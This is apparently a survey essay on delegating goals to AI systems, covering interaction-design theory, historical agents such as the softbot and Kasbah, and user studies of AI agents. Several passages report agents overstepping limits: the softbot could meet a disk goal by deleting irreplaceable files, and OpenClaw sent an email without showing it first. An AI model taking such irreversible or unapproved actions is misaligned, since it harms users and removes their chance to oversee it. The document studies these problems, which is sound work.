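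According to *Interactive AI Alignment*, all three gulfs may be impossible to close completely once systems become advanced enough. For the last gulf, Terry and colleagues distinguish verifying that a result does the job from understanding it, and both can be hard. Twelve referees spent four years on a computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, and could not certify it. In 2016, the program AlphaGo made a move that surprised experts at the board game Go, who could not be sure whether it was brilliant or a blunder until detailed analysis showed that it was excellent.

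### Three reasons for leaving something out

Terry and colleagues treat a missing detail as something for the user and the system to settle together, but this assumes that the user has a view. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues use six properties to classify intent in 198 papers about interactive AI systems, published between 2016 and August 2026. Three concern what the user wants: how high-level the intent is, what it leaves open, and how firmly the user holds it. The others are how directly the user expresses it, who shaped it, and how long the system keeps acting on it.

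The most important property of an intent for delegation is what it leaves open. The researchers draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who observed that people commit to an end without settling every detail of how to reach it. A detail can be missing for three reasons, shown here with the toast example.

| Why the detail is missing | In the toast | What a system can usefully do |
|---|---|---|
| Any reasonable choice will do (underconstrained) | "Thirty years" or "three decades" | Pick one and let the user change it |
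| The user has an answer but has not given it (underexpressed) | Leave out the story about the boat | Ask, or propose an interpretation for the user to correct |
| The user has no answer yet but would care about it (indeterminate) | End with a joke or with thanks | Show alternatives so that the user can form a preference |

The request "Write a toast for Taylor" reads the same in all three cases, so the system has to guess which kind of gap it faces, and each wrong guess does a different kind of harm. Asking about "three decades" wastes the user's time. Including the boat story without asking is an error, but one the user will notice. Choosing an ending without asking does harm that is harder to spot, because the user had no preference about it beforehand. They may like the joke well enough and never find out that they would have preferred the thanks.

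In that last case the system has decided part of what the user wants as well as how to produce it. Ram, Kumaran and colleagues warn of "induced" intents, where people come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea. The risk grows as systems get better at anticipating what users want, and users cannot guard against it by comparing the result with their goal, because the goal has changed.

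The researchers found two other gaps in current systems, besides the lack of a lasting record of inferred wishes that users can edit. Few systems track who contributed what, though the design tool CoExploreDS does, using the fill of each item on the screen to show whether the person or the AI wrote it. Almost none distinguish a tentative wish from a firm one, so they act on whatever the user says, even if the user is only musing that it might be nice to move Friday's meeting. The researchers suggest that a system should offer a preview when a wish is likely but weakly held, and act only when the user is committed.

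They also found that systems tend to generate candidates for the user to react to, even when the user already has a definite answer and could state it. Generating candidates is easy, so it has become the default.

These findings describe how designers think about users. The researchers coded the assumptions about user intent built into each system, because a paper about a system does not show what its users wanted. The survey covered tools for open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, and excluded systems for monitoring or operational control. It therefore provides little evidence about agents that handle a person's bookings or bank account, where mistaking a passing thought for an instruction would do the most damage.

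### The supervisor's problem

Nielsen borrows from the study of factories and cockpits when he writes that the user turns from an operator into a supervisor. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, define supervisory control as the human work of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Delegating to an AI agent fits this definition well because the user starts the work with a prompt, watches its progress, and adjusts it with further prompts.

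The best-known account of what goes wrong is the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a plant because they consider its operators unreliable, and then leave the operators the tasks that the designers could not automate. The operators have to watch for failures and take over when one occurs, and automation makes them worse at both.

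Taking over requires skill and knowledge, and both fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few actions, and the output changes smoothly. A beginner overshoots and corrects too far, so the output swings around the target. An expert who has spent years only watching may perform like a beginner, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge noted a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have.

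Watching an automated system is no easier. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Managers tried making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to contain.

Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to a perfectly attentive supervisor. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to check that it is doing the job well. The operator cannot follow the computer's calculations as fast as it makes them, and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task".

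She argued that if people must check the details of a computer's decisions, the computer should use methods they can follow, at a speed they can follow, even when this is not the most efficient way to work. Her argument anticipated process alignment by forty years. It also showed a drawback, since users who want to follow every step give up some of the speed that made them delegate. She cited an experiment in which operators performed worse with a computer's help than without it, because they went on making the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

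Some of this applies poorly to office work. A plant can go wrong in seconds, but someone reviewing an AI-written report can usually spend an afternoon on it, and Bainbridge thought that people without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. In another respect, the chatbot user is worse off than the plant operator. Engineers set target values for a plant, and a display can show them to the operator, but a toast has no such values. Practice keeps both operators and writers able to step in, but it also gives writers the standard by which they judge a text. A writer who stops practising loses that standard, and no display can replace it.

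*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a shift from supervising automated processes to evaluating AI-generated work, and adds that a person can keep prompting, reviewing and approving while paying only superficial attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that "oversight degrades the overseer." Nielsen also warns that people who never need to learn how a system works will lose their skills and become passengers.

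Better systems do not remove the problem. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift. An employer can require this, but few people who use a computer to write toasts will regularly write one themselves to keep in practice.

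### New gulfs, or the old two?

In the last few years, researchers have added envisioning, specification, process and validation gulfs to the original gulfs of execution and evaluation. Norman's bath example suggests a test for the new gulfs. The bath's designers could narrow one original gulf without narrowing the other, so a new gulf should remain open when both original gulfs have closed.

Most of the newly proposed gulfs appear to reduce to the gulfs of execution and evaluation. Terry and colleagues place the specification gulf inside the gulf of execution and match the validation gulf to the gulf of evaluation. Their process gulf spans both and seems to divide fully between them, since steering the process is execution and inspecting it is evaluation. Even the gulf of envisioning can look like the gulf of execution with "prompts" in place of "actions". *Reflections and New Directions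 for Human-Centered Large Language Models* defines it as the distance between what users intend and the prompts they end up writing.

The 1985 gulfs of execution and evaluation are also still useful. *GUIDE* (2026) presents a tool for designers whose products generate their own screens with AI, and applies the two gulfs to it unchanged. The tool generates many sample screens so that designers can see how the system behaves, which narrows the gulf of evaluation, and lets them make changes directly on the samples, which narrows the gulf of execution. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), on people who build software with AI, keeps both gulfs and argues that the main difficulty has moved from execution to evaluation.

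A longer list of gulfs does not make difficulties easier to sort. When Sabouri and colleagues grouped their spreadsheet users' problems, they put the fear of not knowing what a correction would change under execution, although foreseeing results is the core of envisioning. They put not knowing what to question under envisioning, although questioning a result sounds like evaluation. The shorter list has the same problem. *Repair as Representational Work* classifies a participant's failure to turn a colleague's observation into an instruction as evaluation, though most readers of Norman would call it execution.

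The case for a new gulf depends on the old ones' assumption that both the user's intention and the system's response are settled. *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), a study of people making 3D environments with AI, argues that the classic framing falls short when results vary from run to run and people have to experience them to judge them. Variation alone doesn't require a new gulf, since a tap that gave a different temperature each time would just be a bad tap. An unsettled intention is a bigger difficulty, because it leaves no fixed point from which to measure the distance to the system's response.

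Subramonyam and colleagues argue that the intentionality gap differs from the gulf of evaluation. Designers narrow the gulf of evaluation by improving what the system displays. But a user can read the full text of a toast the system has written and still not know whether it is good.

An interface that accepts a bare goal helps to cause the user's uncertainty about what to ask for. Users of the programs of 1985 still did the task themselves, and doing it taught them what a good result looked like. A defender of the two original gulfs can object that this uncertainty is not a gulf between a person and a machine, since someone who hires a human speechwriter may be just as unsure, and Hutchins and colleagues had already set aside the difficulty of the task itself, which no interface removes. The difficulty does lie in the user, but the theory can no longer treat it as separate from the interface.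 Bainbridge had seen automation have the same effect in control rooms, so the problem is new to the theory of interfaces but not to the theory of automation.

The process gulf is worth naming even if it reduces to the other two, because designers who think only about prompts and outputs may forget the steps in between. The 1985 theory did not need to mention those steps because the user performed them.

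The two readings make different predictions. If the old gulfs are enough, a clear display of every step, with controls to change it, should restore most of the judgement users had when they did the work themselves. If the intentionality gap is real, users with that display will still miss faults they would have caught if they had sketched their own version before reading the system's.

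## The historical record: earlier systems that accepted goals

*Slow AI* (Nielsen, 2025) dates command-based interaction from 1964 to 2023, and in 2026 Nielsen still called its end the first major shift in 60 years. Most people who used a computer in that period did give it one instruction at a time. But database users, some programmers and a few hundred people trying out research software stated the result they wanted and left the method to the computer.

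### Asking a database for an answer

In *SEQUEL* (1974), Chamberlin and Boyce of IBM's San Jose research laboratory described a language for getting information out of tables. They thought computing was moving from listing the steps of a job to describing its result, which they called "declarative" specification. Programmers' time was becoming expensive, and they also wanted accountants, architects and urban planners to use databases without becoming programmers. They thought menus or natural language would work better for people who used computers too rarely to learn a query language.

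Their first example finds the names of the people in a department store's toy department:

```
SELECT NAME
FROM EMP
WHERE DEPT = 'TOY'
```

EMP is a table with a row for each employee. The first line of the query gives the column to return, the second gives the table to search, and the third gives the condition a row must meet. Someone doing this on paper would run a finger down the department column and copy out the name beside each "TOY". The query doesn't specify a procedure. The system, not the user, chooses whether to read every row or, if it keeps an index of departments, to go straight to the right ones. Researchers have worked on making that choice well since the early 1970s, and *An Overview of Query Optimization in Relational Systems* (1998) describes their work as too extensive to capture in a short article.

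SEQUEL grew into SQL, now the standard language of databases, and Chamberlin marked its half-century in *50 years of queries* (2024). SQL users leave the whole method to the database and lose very little by doing so. They can still predict the answer, because every correct method returns the same result, but they can't easily predict how long a query will take, which matters when a table has a billion rows.

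Even the treatment of duplicates, which caused the shopkeeper so much trouble, followed published rules. In the 1974 language, a plain list dropped repeated values, so two people called Lee in the toy department appeared once, but an average included them. Salaries of 8,000, 8,000 and 11,000 therefore averaged 9,000, not the 9,500 that dropping the repeated salary would give. Either rule could confuse a newcomer, but both worked the same way every time and the user could override them.

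So a user can leave the method to the system and still predict the result. "Remove the duplicates" caused trouble because the result also depended on the system's interpretation of the request.

### "What" and "how" depend on where one stands

The slogan "what, not how" was already common when SEQUEL appeared. *An Overview of Nonprocedural Languages* (Leavenworth and Sammet, 1974) lists sixteen names then in use for such languages, including "result specification". It also mentions an earlier language, Absys 1 from the University of Aberdeen, whose users stated facts instead of commands. A user could write X = Y and Y = 2 in either order, and the system would work out that X was 2.

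Leavenworth and Sammet doubted that specifying "what" instead of "how" defined a fixed class of languages, and called the concept "an ever-moving target". Before FORTRAN, one of the first high-level programming languages, a programmer who wanted the value of (B + C) × D + E × F had to write out the separate steps for the machine: fetch B, add C, multiply by D, put the result aside, and so on. At that time the formula itself was a statement of "what", but it became an ordinary instruction once FORTRAN could translate it. Similarly, multiplying two tables of numbers took a whole program in FORTRAN but a single statement in the later language APL.

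Nielsen's illustrator is in the same position. Blurring a layer is one small step to the illustrator, but to a programmer, who would otherwise have to write the arithmetic for every pixel, the blur command names a result. Similarly, the finished cover is an outcome compared with Photoshop commands, but a step for the editor who has to get the September issue out. There was therefore no year in which people went from giving commands to stating outcomes. The size of the result people can ask for in one request can change, and so can the number of people who know how to ask.

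As requests grow, they can leave open what the computer produces as well as how it does the work. One sentence that no system in 1974 could translate asked the computer to calculate the square roots of the prime numbers from 3 to 95 and print them in two columns. The machine could find each prime and print its root before testing the next number, or it could find all 23 primes first. Leavenworth and Sammet discuss this freedom, which affects only speed, since the printed page is the same. But "two columns" could mean the primes with their roots beside them, or the roots alone, split into twelve and eleven. A language model chooses both the order of work and the layout, and the person who typed the sentence may never have noticed that the layout was open.

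Leavenworth and Sammet took another example from a 1972 paper by Feldman. It asks the machine to find integers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* greater than 2, such that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. They present it as Fermat's last theorem in a single line, to show how much a short request could demand. Taken literally, the request is easy to satisfy, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Users wouldn't want that answer, but they have to remember to say "positive" to exclude it. Leavenworth and Sammet wrote that users would like the machine to do what they want and not what they asked for. They suspected that there would never be a sure way to get people to state exactly what they wish, both because languages for stating objectives were poor and because people are vague about what they want.

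### Dijkstra's objection

In *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1979) argued against having people instruct machines in their native language so that the machine carries more of the burden. He objected that the total amount of work is not fixed, because communicating across the interface is also work, and changing the interface can increase the work on both sides. Someone who skips learning a notation may spend the time they saved finding out how the machine interpreted their words.

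His other argument is that a formal text has to obey a few simple rules that catch a great deal of nonsense. A database, for example, will refuse a query that names a column the table doesn't have. High-level programming languages had already turned many silly mistakes into error messages instead of the wrong answers that machine code would have produced, although Dijkstra remarked that some people found the messages more annoying. Ordinary language has no such check, and he wrote that its "naturalness" comes down to the ease of making statements "the nonsense of which is not obvious".

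Dijkstra supported his case for formal symbols with a short history in which Greek mathematics got stuck because it stayed verbal and pictorial, and Europe advanced once Descartes, Leibniz and others had designed good symbols. This history is weak evidence about computers. His better point is that symbols let schoolchildren do what once took a genius, so we should see having to use them as a privilege.

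Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in Dutch or Swahili would be as hard to use as to make. They were hard to make, but he was wrong to expect failure, since millions of people now use them without any training. He imagined a machine that either took loose language as it stood or forced people to tidy it up. Current systems instead translate the loose request into a formal one. When asked who works in toys, a chatbot connected to the store's database can write the three lines of SQL above, and anyone who reads SQL can check them.

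His worry about hidden nonsense applies to everyone who can't or doesn't read the query. Suppose two of the people on the toy counter come from an agency, so the store has no row for them in EMP. The query leaves them out without an error message, because nothing in the formal text is wrong.

### The softbot

The closest precedent for Nielsen's idea appeared 29 years before his article. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a "software robot" that the two built with colleagues at the University of Washington. The user said what they wanted, and the softbot was responsible for "deciding how and when to satisfy the request". It had access to email, file transfer, directories of people and other Internet services, and it planned for itself how to use them.

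Etzioni and Weld's main example is "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). The request leaves open which Mitchell and which documents the user means, whether drafts count, whether to use email or fax, and what to do if the memos are confidential. Etzioni and Weld treated a request as a hint for the softbot to decipher, not as a complete specification. To avoid bothering the user about every gap, the softbot first looked up all the Mitchells at Carnegie Mellon and asked only if there was more than one. If the user left out the university, it estimated how much work it would take to search the whole Internet for Mitchells and asked for a workplace or a city instead. They found that partly specified goals worked best, such as asking for an alert when Etzioni logged in to some computer-science machine at his university. Vaguer goals led to huge searches, and more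 exact ones required pestering the user with questions.

All this looks very much like a present-day AI agent, except in what people could ask for. Users filled in a form, which the program translated into a logical formula. The softbot could use only the services for which somebody had written a logical description by hand, stating what each one needed and what it did. In the abstract of a 2002 talk, *Planning for Intelligent User Interfaces*, Weld himself asked whether it is easier for users to specify goals than to perform the tasks themselves.

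Etzioni and Weld also saw the danger in leaving the method open. Under certain assumptions, any plan their planning program produced was guaranteed to achieve the goal. But if told to bring disk use below 90%, the program could do so by deleting irreplaceable files. They wanted the softbot to refuse destructive changes, put things back as it found them, use valuable resources sparingly and block human actions with unintended consequences, but by 1994 they had implemented none of these safeguards.

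### Shneiderman against Maes

In January and March 1997, Ben Shneiderman and Pattie Maes debated at two conferences whether people should delegate to software at all. Shneiderman, who had coined the term "direct manipulation", argued against agents, while Maes, who ran a research group on agents at the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for them. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

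Shneiderman opened with software demonstrations. One program displayed 1,500 films as coloured dots, arranged by year and popularity, with sliders that filtered them within a tenth of a second. Another plotted 4,700 young offenders against the number of days each had waited for a decision on treatment. The rules allowed 25 days, and many dots lay well above that limit. The researchers first took some odd yellow lines on the plot for a bug, but when they clicked on the dots, they found that one county had brought in a whole group on drug charges on the same day. Shneiderman argued that it would be hard to program an agent to anticipate everything the eye can pick up at a glance. His example also bears on the gulf of envisioning, because nobody could have asked for those yellow lines before seeing them.

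Maes didn't dispute the value of such displays, but thought they suited professionals with tidy data. Twenty years earlier, computers had held only files that their owners put there. The Web changed constantly, belonged to nobody, and was attracting many people with little technical skill. As the number of things to keep track of grew, she saw no solution except to delegate, as people do when they have too much to do.

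She argued that better controls would not change this, using her car as an example. Even if it had a perfect interface for repairing the engine, "I still wouldn't fix it." She would call a mechanic without knowing how the mechanic would do the job, and she did not mind giving up control over the details if the result was more or less satisfactory and saved her time. She agreed it was partly true that agents make people ignorant. She would never learn about cars, which was a pity, but she wanted to learn other things, and that was fine as long as she could always call someone.

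Her position required two things of designers. Users must be able to understand what an agent does and where its limits are, or they will not trust it. They must also be able to hand over tasks without ever feeling out of control, which includes being able to bypass the agent.

For example, a student selling a U2 album on Kasbah, her group's electronic marketplace, could tell an agent to ask $12, go no lower than $9, and finish within two months. The agent then negotiated with buyers or their agents. About 200 people had tested Kasbah, and the group was preparing a trial for the 15,000 people at MIT.

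Maes's order to sell a CD fits Nielsen's 2026 definition of a usable intent almost exactly. It has an outcome (sell the CD), constraints (the floor price and the deadline) and a boundary on what the agent may do (bargain within those limits). Maes also specified a method by telling the agent to be tough and drop the price only near the end. The seller could predict the worst case, a sale at $9 or no sale, and could quickly check the price. But the seller couldn't check whether a less stubborn agent would have sold the CD for $11 in the first week.

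Shneiderman repeatedly raised the issue of responsibility in his answer. He thought the word "agent" encouraged people to blame the computer when the programmers or operators were at fault, and he complained that few agents let users monitor them. In a paper that year, *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, he also doubted that vague statements of goals would usually work. He pointed to pilots who switch off automatic systems whose behaviour they can't foresee.

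At the March debate, Maes suggested that Shneiderman's autofocus camera was a kind of agent. Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with that camera, and Shneiderman later found that most of the slides were out of focus. The camera had focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the frame, which was the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, Wexelblat as the person using it, and the manufacturer for perhaps failing to provide proper feedback.

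Wexelblat's camera focused well, and the poster was presumably sharp, but the camera had chosen the wrong thing to focus on. He did not know he had left that choice to the camera, and he found out only after the debate, when he could not take the pictures again. If the camera had had a screen on the back, he would have noticed the problem after one bad photograph.

Maes and Shneiderman ended up closer than their titles suggested. In the printed statement for the March debate, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*, Maes had written that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation". On stage she called the two approaches complementary. Shneiderman conceded what he called half a point. He was happy for software to adapt out of sight, as a car engine adjusts to the temperature after the driver turns the key, as long as users could still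 predict what would happen. His objection matches the lesson of SQL, since he could accept a hidden method but not an unpredictable result.

Both of their positions have held up unevenly. Shneiderman correctly told the audience that natural-language products for databases and spreadsheets had failed and vanished from the market, but he expected little more from speech, and that forecast proved wrong in the 2020s. Maes had limited herself to tasks where errors did little harm, such as suggesting the wrong Web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that always did the right thing. Agents that edit company files or send messages go beyond that limit. She also agreed that people should be responsible for what their agents do, and did not see why agents raised a special problem. They do raise one, because it is hard for people to take responsibility for steps they have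 not seen.

### Reasonable instead of predictable

Henry Lieberman, who had built one of the agents Maes described, gave a different reply to Shneiderman in 2009. He agreed that predictability helps with simple interfaces but thought ordinary software had long been too complex to be predictable. Users can't say exactly where a picture will land when they insert it into a Microsoft Word document, for example. For anything as complex as Word or Windows, he proposed asking instead whether the behaviour is reasonable.

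This is fair to Word, but it lowers the standard. Users can judge whether software is predictable before it acts, but they can judge whether it acted reasonably only afterwards, and only if they can see what it did. A Word user can see a misplaced picture and move it. The system that cleaned the shop's customer list also followed a reasonable rule, but a shopkeeper who saw only the total could not have spotted its wrong deletions. Lieberman's standard therefore depends on AI programs explaining what they did and why, which he wanted them to do.

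Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research had meanwhile proposed that designers combine automation with direct manipulation instead of choosing between them. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out twelve principles for doing this, which he tried in a program called LookOut. When a user opened an email, LookOut estimated the likelihood that they wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked whether they did, or opened the calendar with a draft appointment for them to correct. If it could not work out the day, it showed the whole week, on the principle that doing less but getting it right is better than guessing.

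The rule behind this is simple arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants the help, *g* the gain if the system acts and the user did want it, and *h* the harm if the system acts and the user did not. Acting beats doing nothing when *p* × *g* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *h*, which is the same as

*p* > *h* / (*g* + *h*)

Suppose opening a calendar is worth 6 if the user wants it and −2 if the user has to close it. The system should then open it whenever it is more than 2/(6 + 2), or 25%, sure that the user wants it. Suppose the system could also delete the email after making the appointment. Deleting is worth 1 if it just saves the user a click and −9 if it loses something important, so the threshold rises to 90%. Asking is an option between acting and doing nothing, for cases where a question does less harm than a wrong guess.

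Horvitz's rule incorporates Shneiderman's demand for reversible actions into an automated system, because an action that is easy to undo has a small *h*. It can also be read as a more exact version of the softbot's policy on when to ask about Mitchell. But someone has to supply the numbers the rule uses. LookOut learned its probabilities from about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to a calendar, and it had only one kind of goal to recognise. A system that accepts any request can cause harms that its designers have not listed. The rule also covers only the decision to act, so a system can be right that the user wants a meeting and still book the wrong room.

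### Batch processing again

The most recent systems have gone back further than any of these, to the long waits of batch processing. In August 2023, Nielsen's *The Need for Speed in AI* called for AI results in less than a second. Two years later, *Slow AI* described runs of many minutes or hours, with a reported extreme of 30 hours, and said that batch processing had come "back from the dead". By August 2026, his *UX Roundup* was discussing tasks that take weeks.

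Nielsen used batch systems in the 1970s and disliked them. He sees much the same problems in long AI runs, where users can't tell whether the work is going in the right direction. He says he has returned to a finished research report after a day of other work and struggled to remember the angle he had wanted to explore.

He thinks the old systems were better in one respect. A deck of punched cards contained explicit instructions, so the result was usually predictable, whereas the result of giving an agent a goal is harder to predict. The owner of a faulty deck usually knew by morning that something was wrong, but an agent that misreads its goal may work all night and deliver a tidy report on the wrong question. However, a batch user could not step in during the run, while an agent's user can check on it, answer a question or stop it if the designer has provided for that.

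Nielsen's main remedy is a "run contract." Before a marketing team's AI drafts 1,500 versions of a newsletter in five languages, it would show the team an estimate of six to ten hours, a budget of $220, and a promise not to email any of the drafts to customers. The team might cut the job to 600 versions and ask for samples halfway. With its time limit, price limit and list of things the agent may not do, the contract is a longer version of the order to sell the U2 album.

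### The open range of requests

The older systems confirm what the Office gallery suggested, that people could ask computers for a result well before 2023. The word "first" applies only to the range of results they could ask for. The difference is clearest when a request falls outside a system's range.

| System | What the user states | What the system settles | A request outside its range |
|---|---|---|---|
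| SQL, from 1974 | Conditions that the data must meet | How to find the data | An error message |
| Softbot, 1994 | A goal, on a form | Which services to use, in what order, and who "Mitchell" is | The form can't express it, or there is no plan |
| Kasbah, 1997 | Price, floor, deadline, tactic | When to sell and to whom | The agent can only buy and sell |
| Chatbots and AI agents, from about 2023 | Anything, in ordinary language | The method, and much of what the request means | Usually an attempt, which may look like success |

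A defender of Nielsen can also argue that a paradigm is what ordinary people use, not what researchers have built. SQL users had to learn a notation, and the softbot and Kasbah were hardly used outside their universities. This is a good argument for dating the change to the 2020s, when people with no training could state almost any goal and get something back. It supports "60 years" less well, because people who work with databases used the idea daily for much of that time.

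The older systems were safe to delegate to because they could take only a limited set of actions, and the new systems don't have that limit. Nobody had to tell a Kasbah agent not to insult the buyer, because it had no way of doing so. A general-purpose agent with access to the seller's email could take the same order and meet both the $9 floor and the deadline, but do so by offering free postage to Norway. Unless the designer has ruled out such offers, the seller has to think to forbid them beforehand.

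## Controlled experiments with users

The theory of the two gulfs predicts that people who state a goal will find it easier to ask for what they want but harder to check the result. Researchers can test for both effects by giving everyone the same tasks and letting only some people delegate the work.

### Fewer clicks in the same time

In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) asked 73 undergraduates to run a small website by doing the same 16 tasks in the same order, such as changing a profile, finding and deleting a post, or adding a user with a particular role. One group of 23 used only the site's menus, buttons and forms. Another 25 could also type requests to a chat assistant that had access to the same operations, and they chose how to do each task. The last 25 had the same options, but the researchers told them to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

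| Average per task | Menus and forms only | Free choice | Told to rely on the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 9.99 | 8.05 | 5.71 |
| Page changes | 2.14 | 1.91 | 1.56 |
| Scrolls | 10.50 | 7.87 | 8.44 |
| Seconds | 48.2 | 51.9 | 46.6 |

Students told to rely on the assistant made 43% fewer clicks and 27% fewer page changes than students without an assistant. The differences in time could have been due to chance, but the groups were too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

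The time saved on clicking may have gone into writing requests, waiting and checking. The measured time includes all three, because the clock for each task started as soon as the previous task ended. The clock stopped when the right operation ran, so any time a student then spent looking over the result counted toward the next task. Dizon and colleagues did not time the parts separately, so their result is consistent with the prediction but does not confirm it.

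The site made the assistant's work unusually easy to check. After each change, the site opened the page showing the new profile or post, so students didn't have to look for it. Dizon and colleagues recorded time, messages and interface use, but not how often students overlooked a mistake.

The students also delegated less than the set-up suggests. On average they sent the assistant fewer than 0.4 messages per task, so they did most tasks by hand, and some of those told to rely on it hardly used it. The experiment therefore compares having access to an assistant with not having one. A few messages could still save many clicks, because one request can replace several steps of finding, opening and editing.

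About half of the variation in how often students used the assistant came from stable differences between them, so a student who used it for one task tended to use it for others. Dizon and colleagues suspect this is because some people trust machines more, but they did not measure trust.

The researchers had expected students to do the riskier operations themselves, since deleting a user can destroy data and reading a list can't. Students sent about 0.39 messages per task for both reading and deleting, 0.35 for creating and 0.25 for updating, and these differences were not statistically significant. But message counts don't measure how carefully students wrote their requests. The site also existed only for the experiment, so deleting the wrong user harmed nobody.

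### An email without a preview

People reacted much more strongly when an agent's action reached someone else. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used a comparable agent. They did five everyday tasks with invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task.

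| Task | The agent succeeded | I trust it | It should ask before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Find the right file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

OpenClaw sent the email without showing it to the student first. The researchers designed the last task to have the highest stakes, yet students felt the least need for approval there, probably because the agent only named a file and they could look at it before submitting anything. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust more when an action is irreversible and visible to others than when the stakes are high. They concede that the two tasks differ in several ways, so they can't say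 which difference matters most.

They call the students' reaction "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without asking. Automation researchers had already named two related problems. In a trust violation, a system that people relied on makes an error, and in an automation surprise, a system does something correct that confuses its operators. By contrast, a student with delegation regret knows what the agent did and may like the result. One wrote, "It was scary to see it send out emails on my behalf". In the schedule task, eight students had a milder reaction when they found that the agent had also saved the schedule as a file on the computer.

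It is debatable whether the email was unauthorised, since the task was to draft and send it, and one student admitted telling the agent to send it once it was written. That student still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". In Nielsen's terms, the students had stated an outcome without a delegation boundary, and they found out where they wanted the boundary when the agent crossed it. A preview would have added a few seconds, which is better than sending a professor an unwanted email.

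Pochampally and colleagues also report that students tolerated imperfect output more readily than unauthorised action. Their study hardly tested tolerance of imperfect output, because the students rated success at 4.3 or higher on every task except the email. The email got the lowest rating for both success and trust, so a weaker draft may explain part of the lost trust. The evidence for regret comes from written answers to a question about what had been most confusing or risky. That wording invites people to name a worry, but it alone is unlikely to explain why all 20 students named the same one, the missing confirmation.

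The study's design is limited because all participants did the tasks in the same order and used a version of OpenClaw that sends email without asking. If the version had shown a preview, participants might not have regretted the email at all, which would fit the researchers' explanation.

The website experiment, in which students delegated deletion as readily as reading, seems to contradict this one, but the two measured different things. Dizon and colleagues counted what students chose to hand over, while the OpenClaw students had to hand over everything and then said how they felt about it. People may delegate a risky step as easily as a safe one and object only when they see it done. If so, an agent can't treat a user's willingness to delegate as consent to every step.

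The studies also seem to disagree about whether delegation depends on the person or the task. Pochampally and colleagues say that students adjusted their trust to the task, but the students differed a good deal in which tasks they trusted the agent with. On a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), their rankings of the tasks by trust agreed at only 0.20. They agreed more, at 0.44, when they ranked the tasks by how much they wanted the agent to ask first.

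### Plans that look right

Fifteen of the 20 OpenClaw students asked for better previews, but a preview helps only if people can spot what is wrong with it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for a task, then carried it out in a simulation, so no real money moved. It ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model that was already old by then.

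Each participant did six tasks under one of four arrangements. Some could edit the plan by adding, deleting, splitting or rewriting steps. Some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out. Some could do both, and the rest could do neither. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

The trust figures in the table follow from He and colleagues' results for the people who could change nothing.

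| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, agent alone | Correct result, user edits the plan and approves each action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 13% |
| Credit card repayment | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Booking a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 52% |
| Changing alarms | Right | 94% | 95% | 82% |
| Return flight | Right | 87% | 98% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | Right | 81% | 6% | 22% |

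Between 79% and 94% of people trusted each plan, but the agent's success rate ranged from 0% to 98% across tasks. People's trust therefore barely predicted which tasks would go wrong.

The currency task shows how a plan can mislead its reader. The user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and, separately, to sell 5,000 dollars. The system turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action, but this plan put both exchanges into one step, so the agent carried out only one. Because the plan covered everything the user had asked for, people could find the fault only by remembering how the system converted steps into actions, which a tutorial had explained. Knowing the goal was not enough to judge the plan, which resembles Subramonyam and colleagues' capability gap. Only about one in ten of the people who could edit the plan ended up with the right result.

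In the trip task, the plan was right, but the agent often chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Success rose only from 6% to 23% when people could approve each action. At least 57% of the people who could not change anything said afterwards that they trusted an outcome that was wrong.

Across the whole experiment, the agent had a perfect plan 717 times and still failed on 235 of them, because it filled in a detail wrongly or could not produce a valid action. A user who approves a plan therefore can't be sure that the agent will carry it out correctly.

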